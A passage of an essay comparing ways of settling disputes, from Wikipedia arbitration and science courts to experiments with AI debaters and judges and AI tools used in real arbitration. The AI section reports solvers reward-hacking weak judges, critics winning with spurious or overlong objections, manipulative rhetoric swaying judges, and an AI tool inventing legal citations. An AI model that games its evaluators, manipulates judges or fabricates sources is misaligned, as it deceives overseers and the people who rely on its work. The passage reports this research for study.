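Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee has heard hundreds of disputes between the volunteers who write the English-language encyclopedia. Editors elect the committee's members, who are also unpaid. The committee takes a case only when other ways of settling the dispute have failed.

The procedure resembles a lawsuit conducted in writing. People first make short statements about whether the committee should take the case. If it does, a period for evidence follows. The standard limits have been 1,000 words and 100 links for each party, and about half that for anyone else. The links usually lead to particular edits, because Wikipedia keeps a public log of every change. A workshop may follow, where participants suggest and criticise draft findings. Finally, the arbitrators vote separately on the principles that apply, what happened and what to do about it. They can ban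 someone from a subject or from the whole site.

But the committee rules on editors' bad behaviour, such as insulting others or repeatedly undoing their changes, and not on what articles should say. In 2009, the law professors David Hoffman and Salil Mehra analysed more than 250 of its decisions and confirmed that it largely ignored the subject of the argument. They concluded that the system did less to make peace between editors than to remove the disruptive ones and keep those who might still be useful.

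The committee has given administrators extra powers to restrict disruptive editors on certain subjects, including COVID-19. An administrator can stop somebody from editing the article on the laboratory leak theory, but neither the administrator nor the committee will rule on whether there was a leak.

The distinction between behaviour and content is hard to maintain when the bad behaviour consists of getting the facts wrong. In 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein accused a group of editors of distorting Wikipedia's articles on the Holocaust in Poland. The committee opened a case and barred several editors from the subject, but it did not say which version of the history was correct. Still, to decide whether someone has misrepresented a source, an arbitrator has to compare the article with the source, which is a narrow judgment about content.

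The committee has occasionally ordered others to settle disputes about content. After years of argument about how the article on Jerusalem should describe the city's status, it called for a structured discussion open to all editors. In 2013, three experienced, uninvolved editors judged the outcome and announced wording that was binding for three years.

The committee may avoid ruling on content simply because its members are not historians or virologists, and because a ruling would be out of date as soon as a better source appeared, but the restriction also suits the evidence it has. The log records everything every editor did, so nobody can hide a document, and two arbitrators who look at the same edit will usually see the same thing. The evidence on the origin of a virus is incomplete, and experts disagree about it. An online discussion could therefore start by giving its adjudicator the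 easier job of deciding whether people had answered the question, quoted each other fairly and kept to the limits, even if nobody trusted the adjudicator to decide who was right.

### Who came, what it cost and who gave in

| | Science court trials | Rootclaim debate | Wikipedia arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Working scientists, though the side that was winning politically was reluctant | Two opponents who volunteered and staked money, one with a partner for the genetics | The editors in the dispute, whom the committee can sanction even if they stay away |
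| What it cost | Mostly the time of scientists and universities | $10,000 for about 200 hours of judging, and $100,000 for the loser | Unpaid time, often weeks of it |
| Whether the losers accepted it | Some fusion critics changed their minds; most other trials produced no loser | Wilf lost the money but kept his opinion | They have to comply or lose access, whether or not they agree |
| Whether anyone could check the answer | Partly, through later research | Only if new records, samples or an infected animal turned up | Yes for what an editor did, but not for whether the article improved |

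People took part when somebody could penalize them for refusing or, in Rootclaim's case, when each side was confident enough to bet. A bet gives people whose view already prevails a reason to take part only if they have $100,000 to risk and don't mind the publicity. No working virologist argued for Rootclaim's side or Miller's. A scientist whose view is already accepted could win some money, but would have to spend months preparing and would make the other view look like a serious rival.

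None of the three shows how often its procedure gets the right answer. The organisers chose questions because people were arguing about them, and people mostly argue about things that nobody can check. Rootclaim's judges might be right nine times in ten or only slightly more often than chance, and one verdict on an unresolved question is not enough to determine which. Measuring their accuracy would take many debates on questions with known answers.

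## What have experiments with AI advocates and judges found?

AI models make it practical to rerun hundreds of disputes with known answers, changing one rule at a time. Most of the researchers who do this are studying how people, or weaker AI models, could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, not how courts work. They hope that a second system arguing the other side will expose the first one's mistakes.

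Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. In their first experiment, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge named 89% of the digits correctly, compared with 59% when the pixels were random. In 2023 and 2024, other teams had debaters argue about a story that the judge could not read, and judges did better than when they heard only one side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Part of the advantage therefore probably came from the evidence that the debaters supplied.

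A debate also uses more computation than a single judgment. Even without advocates, a model that answers a question five times and takes the majority answer often does better than one that answers once. To show that the roles of advocate and judge themselves help, an experiment has to compare debate with a method that uses as much computation without them.

### What an opponent adds

Elasky and colleagues tested whether hearing a critic helps a judge. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also heard the solver alone. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

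| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, which could be chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, which could be chance |

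In the three pairs that improved, the critic helped mostly by getting the judge to approve fewer wrong solutions. The rate of those approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right solutions about as often as before.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Those judges also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but human fact-finders can make the same mistake. If the homeowner's engineer says the slope is too shallow, a judge can repeat this in her reasons or ask to see someone put a level on the pipe.

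The debates had an extra speaker, so the main comparison did not control for computation. The researchers ran only preliminary tests with a second solver in the critic's place. The critic could also agree with the solver, which made it more like a court-appointed expert than an advocate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems by having a weaker model judge its solutions and rewarding whatever the judge accepted. They used a critic that gained only when the solver lost. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

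With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up through many more rounds of training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues compared each method at its best, not at equal computation. But it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

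Here the opponent changed what the solver wrote in the first place. Lawyers similarly think that cross-examination discourages witnesses from lying.

### Rebuttals and word limits

When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, the judges did just as well. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening position. This may be because everyone could see the problem and the solution from the start, so there was no new evidence to rebut. In the cellar case, by contrast, the homeowner had to answer the hydrologist's reliance on a distant rain gauge.

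Rebuttals did help in one version of the training experiment, in which Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker. The solver learned to fool this judge sooner, but adding another round of debate made up for that. A weak judge may need someone to explain why an objection is wrong when a stronger judge could work it out alone.

The training experiment also supports limits on length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem, even those with correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critics for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the contest became balanced again. They acknowledge that a critic with a sound but complicated objection may not have room to explain it.

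They think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They cite another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

### Arguments that mislead the judge

Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates mainly tested manipulative rhetoric. Rules of admissibility are meant to protect fact-finders from some such arguments, which is why O'Keefe suggested borrowing them for AI debate.

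The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment. Some versions steered readers towards the first information they had seen. Others used logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Each reader saw one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

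The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. A debate that would have split readers evenly would go to the manipulator by about 59 to 41. The four techniques seemed to help by similar amounts, but none had a statistically significant effect alone. Extra computation can't account for the result, since readers in both conditions saw six-turn debates.

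Ordinary bad arguments may have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues first tried the rewritten debates on six AI models and kept only those that had swayed at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out a fallacy or asked what the jargon meant. The experiment shows that arguments a rule could exclude can sway judges, but it didn't test whether excluding them works better than letting the other side answer them.

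### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges, 507 people and several weaker AI models, chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

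| Judge | What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One expert arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, by weighted vote | A debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | A debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for people is less impressive than it looks, because they were right less than half the time at first and could have reached 50% by guessing. The people who heard one expert started at 51%, so they could not have gained this way. But 57.6% is better than guessing, and the weighted vote, which counted some judges' votes more than others', was more accurate still.

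The two AI models in the table started without an assigned belief and could already answer most of the questions correctly, so there was less room for the debate to improve their answers and more for it to worsen them. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance. In the other settings, debate helped some AI judges and made others worse.

Larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate, whether they voted or discussed the question first. When the panel consisted of copies of one model, outnumbered judges changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even when the right judges had been more confident. On panels of different models, outnumbered judges changed their answers more often when they were wrong. Shared mistakes, the same problem that weakens Condorcet's theorem, are more common among copies of one model than they would be among five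 human judges.

The single expert had as many rounds as the debaters, but the comparison did not control for computation. That could have affected the gains, but it can't explain why adding AI judges, which used more computation, didn't help.

### The same computation without the roles

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) is the fairest test of whether the roles are worth using. It gave every procedure the same 300 claims and the same packet of evidence for each claim, with irrelevant passages surrounding the useful ones. None of the procedures could search for more evidence, so the packet served as the record.

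In the tribunal, an advocate and a challenger both quote passages about the claim. A program checks that each quotation appears in the packet. An auditor then decides what the quotation proves, without knowing which side offered it or what that side said it proved. The program admits the quotation only if the auditor's reading matches that side's, and then applies a fixed rule to reach the verdict. If no quotation is admitted, the tribunal gives no verdict.

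| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One small model as judge | 186 |
| One larger model of the same family as judge | 156 |
| The small model asked five times, with a majority vote | 196 |
| The tribunal alone | 153 to 164 |
| The small model, overruled wherever the tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

Asking the judge five times and taking the majority vote worked as well as adding the tribunal, and used about the same computation. The tribunal alone did worse because it declined to decide almost half the claims. When it did decide, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. Unlike a majority vote, the tribunal also left a list of checked quotations that a reader can inspect. However, the tribunal overturned 4% to 5% of the verdicts that the judge had got right.

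Changing the auditor's model affected the outcome much more than changing the two advocates' models, which suggests that better advocates add little once both sides have the same documents. But using a larger auditor, or one from another company's model family, did not make the verdicts more reliable.

The experiment also tested whether the judges would rely only on the record. When the researchers removed the useful evidence and left only irrelevant passages, the judges and the tribunal still reached verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been correct, because the models could have remembered the answer from their training. A court would still object, since neither side had a chance to challenge what the models remembered.

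Pavlíček and colleagues hid the proposers' readings from the auditor because earlier research on AI judges found that a model that sees someone else's score tends to move towards it. Telling the model to disregard the score doesn't remove the effect. Human judges also had trouble disregarding inadmissible settlement demands.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* also reviews older experiments in which several models discuss a question and revise their answers. In one, most of the apparent benefit of discussion came from taking a majority vote of the first answers. In another study, discussion scored 1.3 points higher than repeated answering with equal computation, a difference within the margin of error.

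*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for discussion on 264 questions from Japanese civil law. A typical question gives a rule that lets people cancel contracts made by an adult under guardianship, except contracts for daily necessities, and asks whether a guardian can cancel a purchase of daily necessities. Three copies of a model, each playing a different kind of expert, discussed the answer until they agreed or took a vote. This was more like a panel of judges conferring than two parties arguing against each other.

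When copies of a model with 30 billion parameters (a measure of its size) discussed questions until they agreed, 88.5% of their answers were correct, compared with 80.7% for a majority vote of three separate answers. For a stronger model, the majority vote was slightly more accurate, at 90.0% against 88.6% for discussion. For the weakest model, discussion reduced accuracy from 73.1% to 64.5%, apparently because the copies endorsed each other's mistakes. Adding participants helped modestly, but adding rounds of discussion made the answers worse.

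This comparison only partly controls for computation. Three models talking for three rounds produce nine responses, while the alternative produced three. Nguyen and colleagues also used a setting that makes a model's answers vary very little, so the three separate answers were probably nearly identical, and a majority vote could correct few errors.

### What people could copy

An online group could easily try the shortest format that worked in these experiments: an answer, one independent objection and a judge who checks the objection. It suits problems like calculating the flow through a pipe, where a judge can verify a calculation she could not have done herself. Elasky and colleagues have not tested it on questions whose answers nobody can check. Groups could also copy the blind audit by asking someone to read each quoted source and say what it proves before learning which side cited it.

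The findings about rebuttals are harder to apply to the dispute between the homeowner and the builder. The two advocates in these experiments had the same evidence, so neither could hide something like the site notebook. We can therefore learn almost nothing from them about disclosure, or about replies that reveal a fact only one side knew. AI advocates also don't have $90,000 at stake, and they don't get tired or lose their tempers. Extra rounds made the answers about Japanese law worse, but those models, unlike the homeowner and the builder, had no assigned sides to keep to and could adopt each other's mistakes.

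Human judges may gain more from a debate than the AI judges did, at least on subjects they know little about. But the people who read the detective stories were easy to manipulate when nobody answered the manipulation.

### AI in real disputes

An AI system can already help decide disputes similar to the cellar case. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings as an alternative to court, opened its AI Arbitrator to construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it trained the system on its own past construction awards. Both parties have to agree to use the system.

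The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the steps:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources.
2. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. The AI analyses the main issues, and a human arbitrator reviews its analysis.
4. The AI drafts a decision, and the human arbitrator revises and issues it.

The homeowner could correct the AI if it misread the slope in her engineer's report. But the parties don't see the analysis of the issues or the draft, so she couldn't correct a mistake made at the third step. Parties in court don't see a judge's drafts either. The arbitrator is supposed to catch such mistakes, though a person who starts from a finished draft may be reluctant to change it.

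The association advertises savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association has also claimed a larger time saving of 40% to 50%, because cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent, so neither claim can rest on many finished cases.

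In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched a simulator that predicts a decision from one party's submissions. The builder could use it before deciding whether to settle. He should treat its prediction with caution, because the AI judges in the programming and puzzle experiments approved too many wrong answers when they heard only one side.

An arbitrator in Quebec relied on AI without any such system. A care provider and its association had claimed about C$1.2 million in back payments from the public health authority. Their contract gave them 90 days to object to a refusal, but they took nearly three years, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim. However, an AI tool had invented every legal authority he cited. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026, the first publicly reported decision of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court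 Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the court reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. The arbitrator had not checked the invented sources that were central to his reasons, so he had in effect handed the decision to someone else. The court told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. It did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and an award with a few unimportant false citations might have survived. The new arbitrator may find that the claim was too late, so the first result could have been right even though nobody had properly reasoned to it.

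Invented citations are easy to find once someone looks. Simson (2026) asks in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when an award contains no invented citations. If an arbitrator let a model decide the case and then checked every citation, the award would look like his own work.

In September 2026, Quebec's courts jointly adopted guidelines that allow generative AI for some supporting tasks but reserve legal reasoning, the assessment of evidence and deliberation for judges, according to Saint-Arnaud (2026), in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*. A judge may use AI to translate or polish text she has written, but not to draft her reasons, according to Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. California is more permissive. Judges there are testing an AI assistant, and litigants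 won't know whether it is reviewing their case, according to Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*.

Some lawyers and academics have started testing AI outside live cases. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how the lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court and the justices' real questions. He concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average advocate there, although the model sometimes missed the point of a question. Because the test covered only advocacy, it gives little idea of how well a model would judge.

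Eric Posner and Shivam Saran ran a more informative test of judging in 2025. They gave GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges, in versions that varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. Sympathy had influenced the human judges more than precedent, while precedent influenced GPT-4o more than sympathy. Whether that makes GPT-4o a better judge depends on what people want from a judge, but the method shows which factors influence a decision.

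An arbitration service could do the same with its closed files. It could compare the AI's decisions with those of human arbitrators, as Kalven and Zeisel compared juries with judges, and then change one thing at a time, such as which party's documents come first. It could also remove the decisive documents. If the AI still ruled confidently on the cellar without both experts' reports, it would be relying on something that neither the homeowner nor the builder had been able to answer.

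## Why might a courtroom be the wrong model for discussion?

The AI advocates in those experiments answered whenever the researchers prompted them, but people can ignore a question, hold back a document or never turn up, and a forum has fewer ways than a court to deal with them. Critics of the courtroom model also object that courts have aims besides truth, and that few disagreements resemble a lawsuit. Some would drop opposing sides and have people work out the answer together.

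### Nobody has to answer

The objection about compulsion has three steps:

1. Court procedure brings out information because people lose something if they refuse to cooperate.
2. A forum cannot make anyone lose anything for refusing.
3. The procedure will therefore fail in a forum whenever somebody would rather not cooperate.

Step 1 is true of most of the cellar case. The builder answers paragraph 3 because ignoring it could cost him $90,000. If he defied an order to produce his notebook, the judge could treat the bad slope as proved, make him pay the homeowner's legal costs, or decide the whole case against him. A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something important commits a crime. The court can also order outsiders, such as the firm that supplied the pipe, to hand over their records.

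Step 2 is too strong, because people can agree in advance to put something at risk, as Rootclaim's debaters did. Suppose the homeowner and the builder each deposit $500 and lose it if they leave a numbered claim unanswered for a week. Anyone can see whether an answer has arrived, so the deposit only has to be worth more to the builder than staying silent. Deterring him from hiding the notebook is much harder. If hiding it is worth $2,000 to him in future business and he has a 10% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $20,000.

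A deposit can also make silence more informative. Suppose that without a deposit, 60% of people with a good answer stay silent, and so do 90% of people without one. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If a deposit reduces those figures to 10% and 60%, the ratio rises to 6, and readers can reasonably hold an unanswered claim against the person who ignored it.

| What a court can do | What a forum could use instead | What would still be missing |
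|---|---|---|
| Give judgment against someone who never answers | A deposit, and a public note that the claim went unanswered | Any hold over people who never joined |
| Order a party to produce documents | An agreed list of documents, with a signed statement that it is complete | A way to discover what someone left off the list |
| Punish lies under oath | A lasting public record of each person's false statements | Any effect on people who can open a new account |
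| Order outsiders to produce records | Polite requests and freedom of information laws | Most private records |
| Enforce the decision | Money that a third party holds from the start | Anything worth more than that money |

Agreed rules seem to work well in arbitration, which people enter by consent. But courts will usually enforce an arbitrator's award, so legal compulsion backs the agreement. Reputation can also push people to follow rules, though it works best on those who expect to face the same audience again.

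Courts also give each side a reason to work hard. One reader of *Inquisitive vs. adversarial rationality*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out that people arguing online have limited time and lose little if they fail to persuade anyone, so their arguments may not be the best available. A propagandist could also pose as a supporter of the other side and post bad arguments for it.

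Step 3 is therefore right about hidden information but mostly wrong about the rest. A forum controls its own pages, so it can enforce turns, word limits and numbered claims itself. But it has no good substitute for disclosure, which supplies the kind of clues that adversarial procedure needed in Block's experiment.

### Courts want more than the truth

A court has to end disputes, encourage people to settle, and influence how people behave before any harm occurs. If these aims have shaped its rules, the rules may not suit a discussion meant to find the truth.

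Kaplow gives the strongest support for this worry, arguing that the designers of a legal system should aim at good consequences for society and value accuracy only as far as it contributes to them. Spending a country's entire income on one injury claim would get closer to the truth but would ruin the country. He says designers have to ask what more accuracy would change before deciding how much to pursue, just as a doctor cannot value a more precise test without knowing how the result would affect the treatment.

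Suppose the two sides spend $6,000 on valuers to find out whether the ruined furniture was worth $8,000 or $12,000. When the builder laid the pipe in March, he had no idea what the homeowner kept in her cellar, so a court that finds the exact figure makes him no more careful than one that uses an average. Kaplow's own example is the future earnings of a person injured in a car accident, which no driver could have predicted. Precision still helps a victim who cannot easily bear the loss. But each side will pay for a valuer whenever it expects to gain more than the fee, even though its gain is the other side's loss. Kaplow concludes that a court might sometimes do best by committing to ignore true information.

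His argument also shows why copying one rule at a time can go wrong. Suppose a claim is worth $10,000 and costs $1,500 to bring. A homeowner who knows she has only a 20% chance of winning sues, because she expects to receive $2,000. If the court adds a $1,000 filing fee, she doesn't. Someone with a 60% chance still sues, and the court can lower the standard of proof to deter careless builders as much as before. Kaplow finds that in some settings this combination is cheaper and also deters less harmless behaviour, because claimants often know more than the court about the strength of their claims. A forum that borrowed the low standard but let anyone start a dispute for free would lose the fee's protection against weak claims.

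Some court rules would clearly mislead a forum. The one-year limit on reopening a judgment, lawyer-client privilege, and the rules against mentioning settlement offers or later repairs all serve aims other than truth. A forum that adopted them would lose evidence and probably gain little.

Even so, the duty to answer each allegation, the limits on rebuttal and the ban on private contact with the judge all help people find mistakes, whatever else they do. Anyone borrowing from the courts can ask what each rule is for and leave out those that serve an aim their forum doesn't have. Kaplow says his message is not "anti-truth". His question about consequences is also useful online, where people can spend weeks on a detail that would change nobody's decision.

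### Most disagreements are not about a drain

The blogger Scott Alexander often gets grant applications from people who want to improve debate, and he turns them all down. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (May 2026), he says he has seen a dozen such projects fail. He mainly criticizes software that draws an argument's premises and conclusions as circles joined by arrows, but much of what he says also applies to pleadings.

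Alexander starts with the claim that lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic hurt the economy. People can argue for a long time about whether this is true, and the accurate answer is that certain lockdowns hurt certain economic indicators in certain circumstances. Even if everyone accepts the claim, it doesn't follow that lockdowns were bad. To conclude that, people would have to know how large the harm was, add the other harms, subtract the benefits, do this for a particular lockdown and agree on how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Someone could still reply that lockdowns violated civil rights, whatever their harms and benefits. A larger argument map would include more of these points, but Alexander thinks it would still encourage people to attack a single link and claim to have won, when the conclusion ought to be a probability.

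He also thinks arguments rarely depend on a false fact or a logical fallacy. Most people who have to give up a false fact happily carry on arguing on other grounds. On a panel about why people disagree over the dangers of AI, the best explanation he heard was that some people trust a theoretical argument that AI could improve very rapidly, while others distrust such arguments and expect change to be slow, as it usually is. Nobody there had made a mistake that a referee could point out.

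Alexander's next reason is that hardly anyone wants a better argument. A debating site needs two people who disagree on a topic and are free at about the same time. He thinks people who seem to love arguing online mostly like taking shots at their opponents, and the argument follows by accident. He doesn't enjoy arguing himself. He likes to publish his opinion, and he describes replying to critics as "an unfortunate step" before everyone agrees with him.

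Finally, he asks why nobody has managed this in two thousand years. People have learned some formal logic and some rules of thumb about evidence, but he can't think of a new format for arguing that caught on. The closest he can find is Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to persuade them, but he considers it a community rather than a new format.

Courts are a partial exception to his last point, since their format for arguing has lasted for centuries. They avoid the lockdown problem because the law determines what follows from the facts. If the builder's bad work caused the flood, he has to pay, and nobody needs to debate theories of value first. In the lockdown argument, people disagree about both the facts and what would follow from them. The farmers in Minnesota raised a similar objection when the governor offered them a science court limited to health and safety.

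### A map for everyone else

Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public controversies. Joyce wrote a reply to Alexander called *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* and had Claude rewrite it in Alexander's style. Joyce has looked at about 168 projects in this field and agrees that an app for settling fights on social media will fail, but thinks Alexander is wrong about who the users are. The map is for a city councillor who has to vote tomorrow, a mediator, or an undecided citizen, rather than the people arguing, who don't need it. Similarly, a trial's record is mainly for the jury, the appeal judges and students a century later, rather than the lawyers.

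Joyce believes the endless sub-questions about lockdowns are exactly what a map should contain. The Society Library's map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear power plant, holds 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 sources. People spent roughly 8,000 hours on it and stopped when the grant ran out. The library's maps use more than 20 kinds of link, such as "qualifies" and "makes less probable", so they don't force everything into strict logic. Joyce thinks maps help because nobody can hold a thousand-part argument in their head. Joyce cites as precedents Socrates's dialogues, Thomas Aquinas's objections and replies, and Wikipedia, which organises contested claims and has an enormous audience.

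This is a good answer to the problem of finding users. It also helps with compulsion, because a map maker can work from published documents without either side taking part. But the Diablo Canyon map took 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person, although Joyce says AI now helps the library build maps ten times as large. Joyce also lists a senator and several cities among those who have asked for the library's help, but offers no test of whether it improved their decisions.

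Joyce accepts Alexander's point that people often disagree about how to weigh different kinds of evidence. A map can show a reader that one side trusts theoretical arguments about AI and the other doesn't, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust them. In court an adjudicator decides for everyone, and the losing side has to accept the decision. A forum's adjudicator could also decide, but readers who weigh the evidence differently would have no reason to accept the decision.

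### What happens to people who argue a side

Procedures with advocates may also create disagreement. If people come to believe whatever they argue, assigning sides could turn two open-minded people into opponents.

In 1993 the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues began testing this with a Texas lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of evidence, made one the claimant and the other the defendant, and asked each to predict what a real judge had awarded. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the case again with 98 business students. The claimant wanted $100,000, and the judge had awarded $30,560. The students could earn money or marks for an accurate prediction, so they had a reason to be honest. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each student $5,000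 in pretend legal fees.

Before predicting the award, half of the pairs read that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then wrote down as many of these weaknesses as they could find in theirs.

| | Ordinary preparation (26 pairs) | Listed their own weaknesses first (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher the claimant's prediction was | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
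| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Listing weaknesses removed most of the gap. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected their opponents to have it but thought they themselves were immune.

The bias seems to begin while people are reading the evidence. In 1995 the same group found that pairs were less likely to settle if they knew their roles before they read it. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated this experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and got largely similar results, although the average effect was about half as large.

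*Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012) reports a survey of law students after mock appeals at four American law schools. Although lawyers learn to see both sides, most of the students believed that the law favoured the side they had been assigned, largely at random. The more overconfident students also tended to be worse advocates, in the opinion of their writing teachers.

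The students had typically spent more than 30 hours on those cases, but the bias can appear much faster. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students argue a Supreme Court case about insider trading in class. Most had 40 minutes or less with the case before they predicted the winner. Half of those who had argued for the government thought it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of those who had played a judge. Some students first read a reminder to give their opinion "as a neutral, sober observer", which had no detectable effect, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. As Spamann notes, the 30-point gap between the two sides is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased.

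Being assigned a side sways experienced debaters less. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four international competitions and found effects about a fifth of the average size in laboratory studies. Debaters at these competitions learn their side 15 minutes before they speak. By the time they stood up, the two sides differed by 7 percentage points in how likely they thought it was that facts supporting one side were true. After an hour of hearing each other's arguments, the gap was still about 5 points. The gap in their confidence about which side's case would win in other rooms grew slightly, from 6 points to 8. A tenfold increase in the prize for accurate answers didn't clearly help.

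Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case doesn't always reduce bias either. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested this with 468 students from 12 law schools. The exercise reduced bias in the students' predictions of what a court would award, but not in their views of what would be fair. The paper also describes a study of practising lawyers with real cases, in which a similar exercise failed.

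Together, these experiments are a good reason not to let advocates decide anything. Courts already follow that rule, so the bias does less harm there than in a discussion that ends only when the two sides agree, though it probably still makes settlement harder. A forum could reduce the harm with little effort by having people read the evidence before they learn or choose a side, and by asking each side to publish the weaknesses in its own case. Many people online are already committed to a side, though, and assigning them that side adds no bias.

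### Reasoning together instead

One alternative is double crux, which the Center for Applied Rationality, a California nonprofit, developed for its workshops. Each person looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the question they disagree on if it proved false. Once they find a crux that matters to both of them, they investigate it instead of that question.

In the cellar dispute, the homeowner might say that she would stop blaming the builder if a pipe with the correct slope would also have backed up. The builder might say that he would accept the blame if it would not have. In one conversation, they have found the question that a court took months of pleadings, disclosure and expert reports to reach. But double crux relies on both sides being honest, which court procedure tries not to do. The builder also has to admit that the slope was wrong, and with $90,000 at stake,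 he has a strong reason to name a different crux and not mention the notebook.

The evidence for double crux comes mostly from people who teach or use it. The evidence is better for a related method, adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and say beforehand what each result would mean. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez used it to find out why their goal-setting experiments had given different results. With a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator, they traced most of the difference to how each had instructed participants.

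In 2023 Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth resolved another conflict this way. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, while Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. With Barbara Mellers as facilitator, they reanalysed the data and found that happiness levelled off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people.

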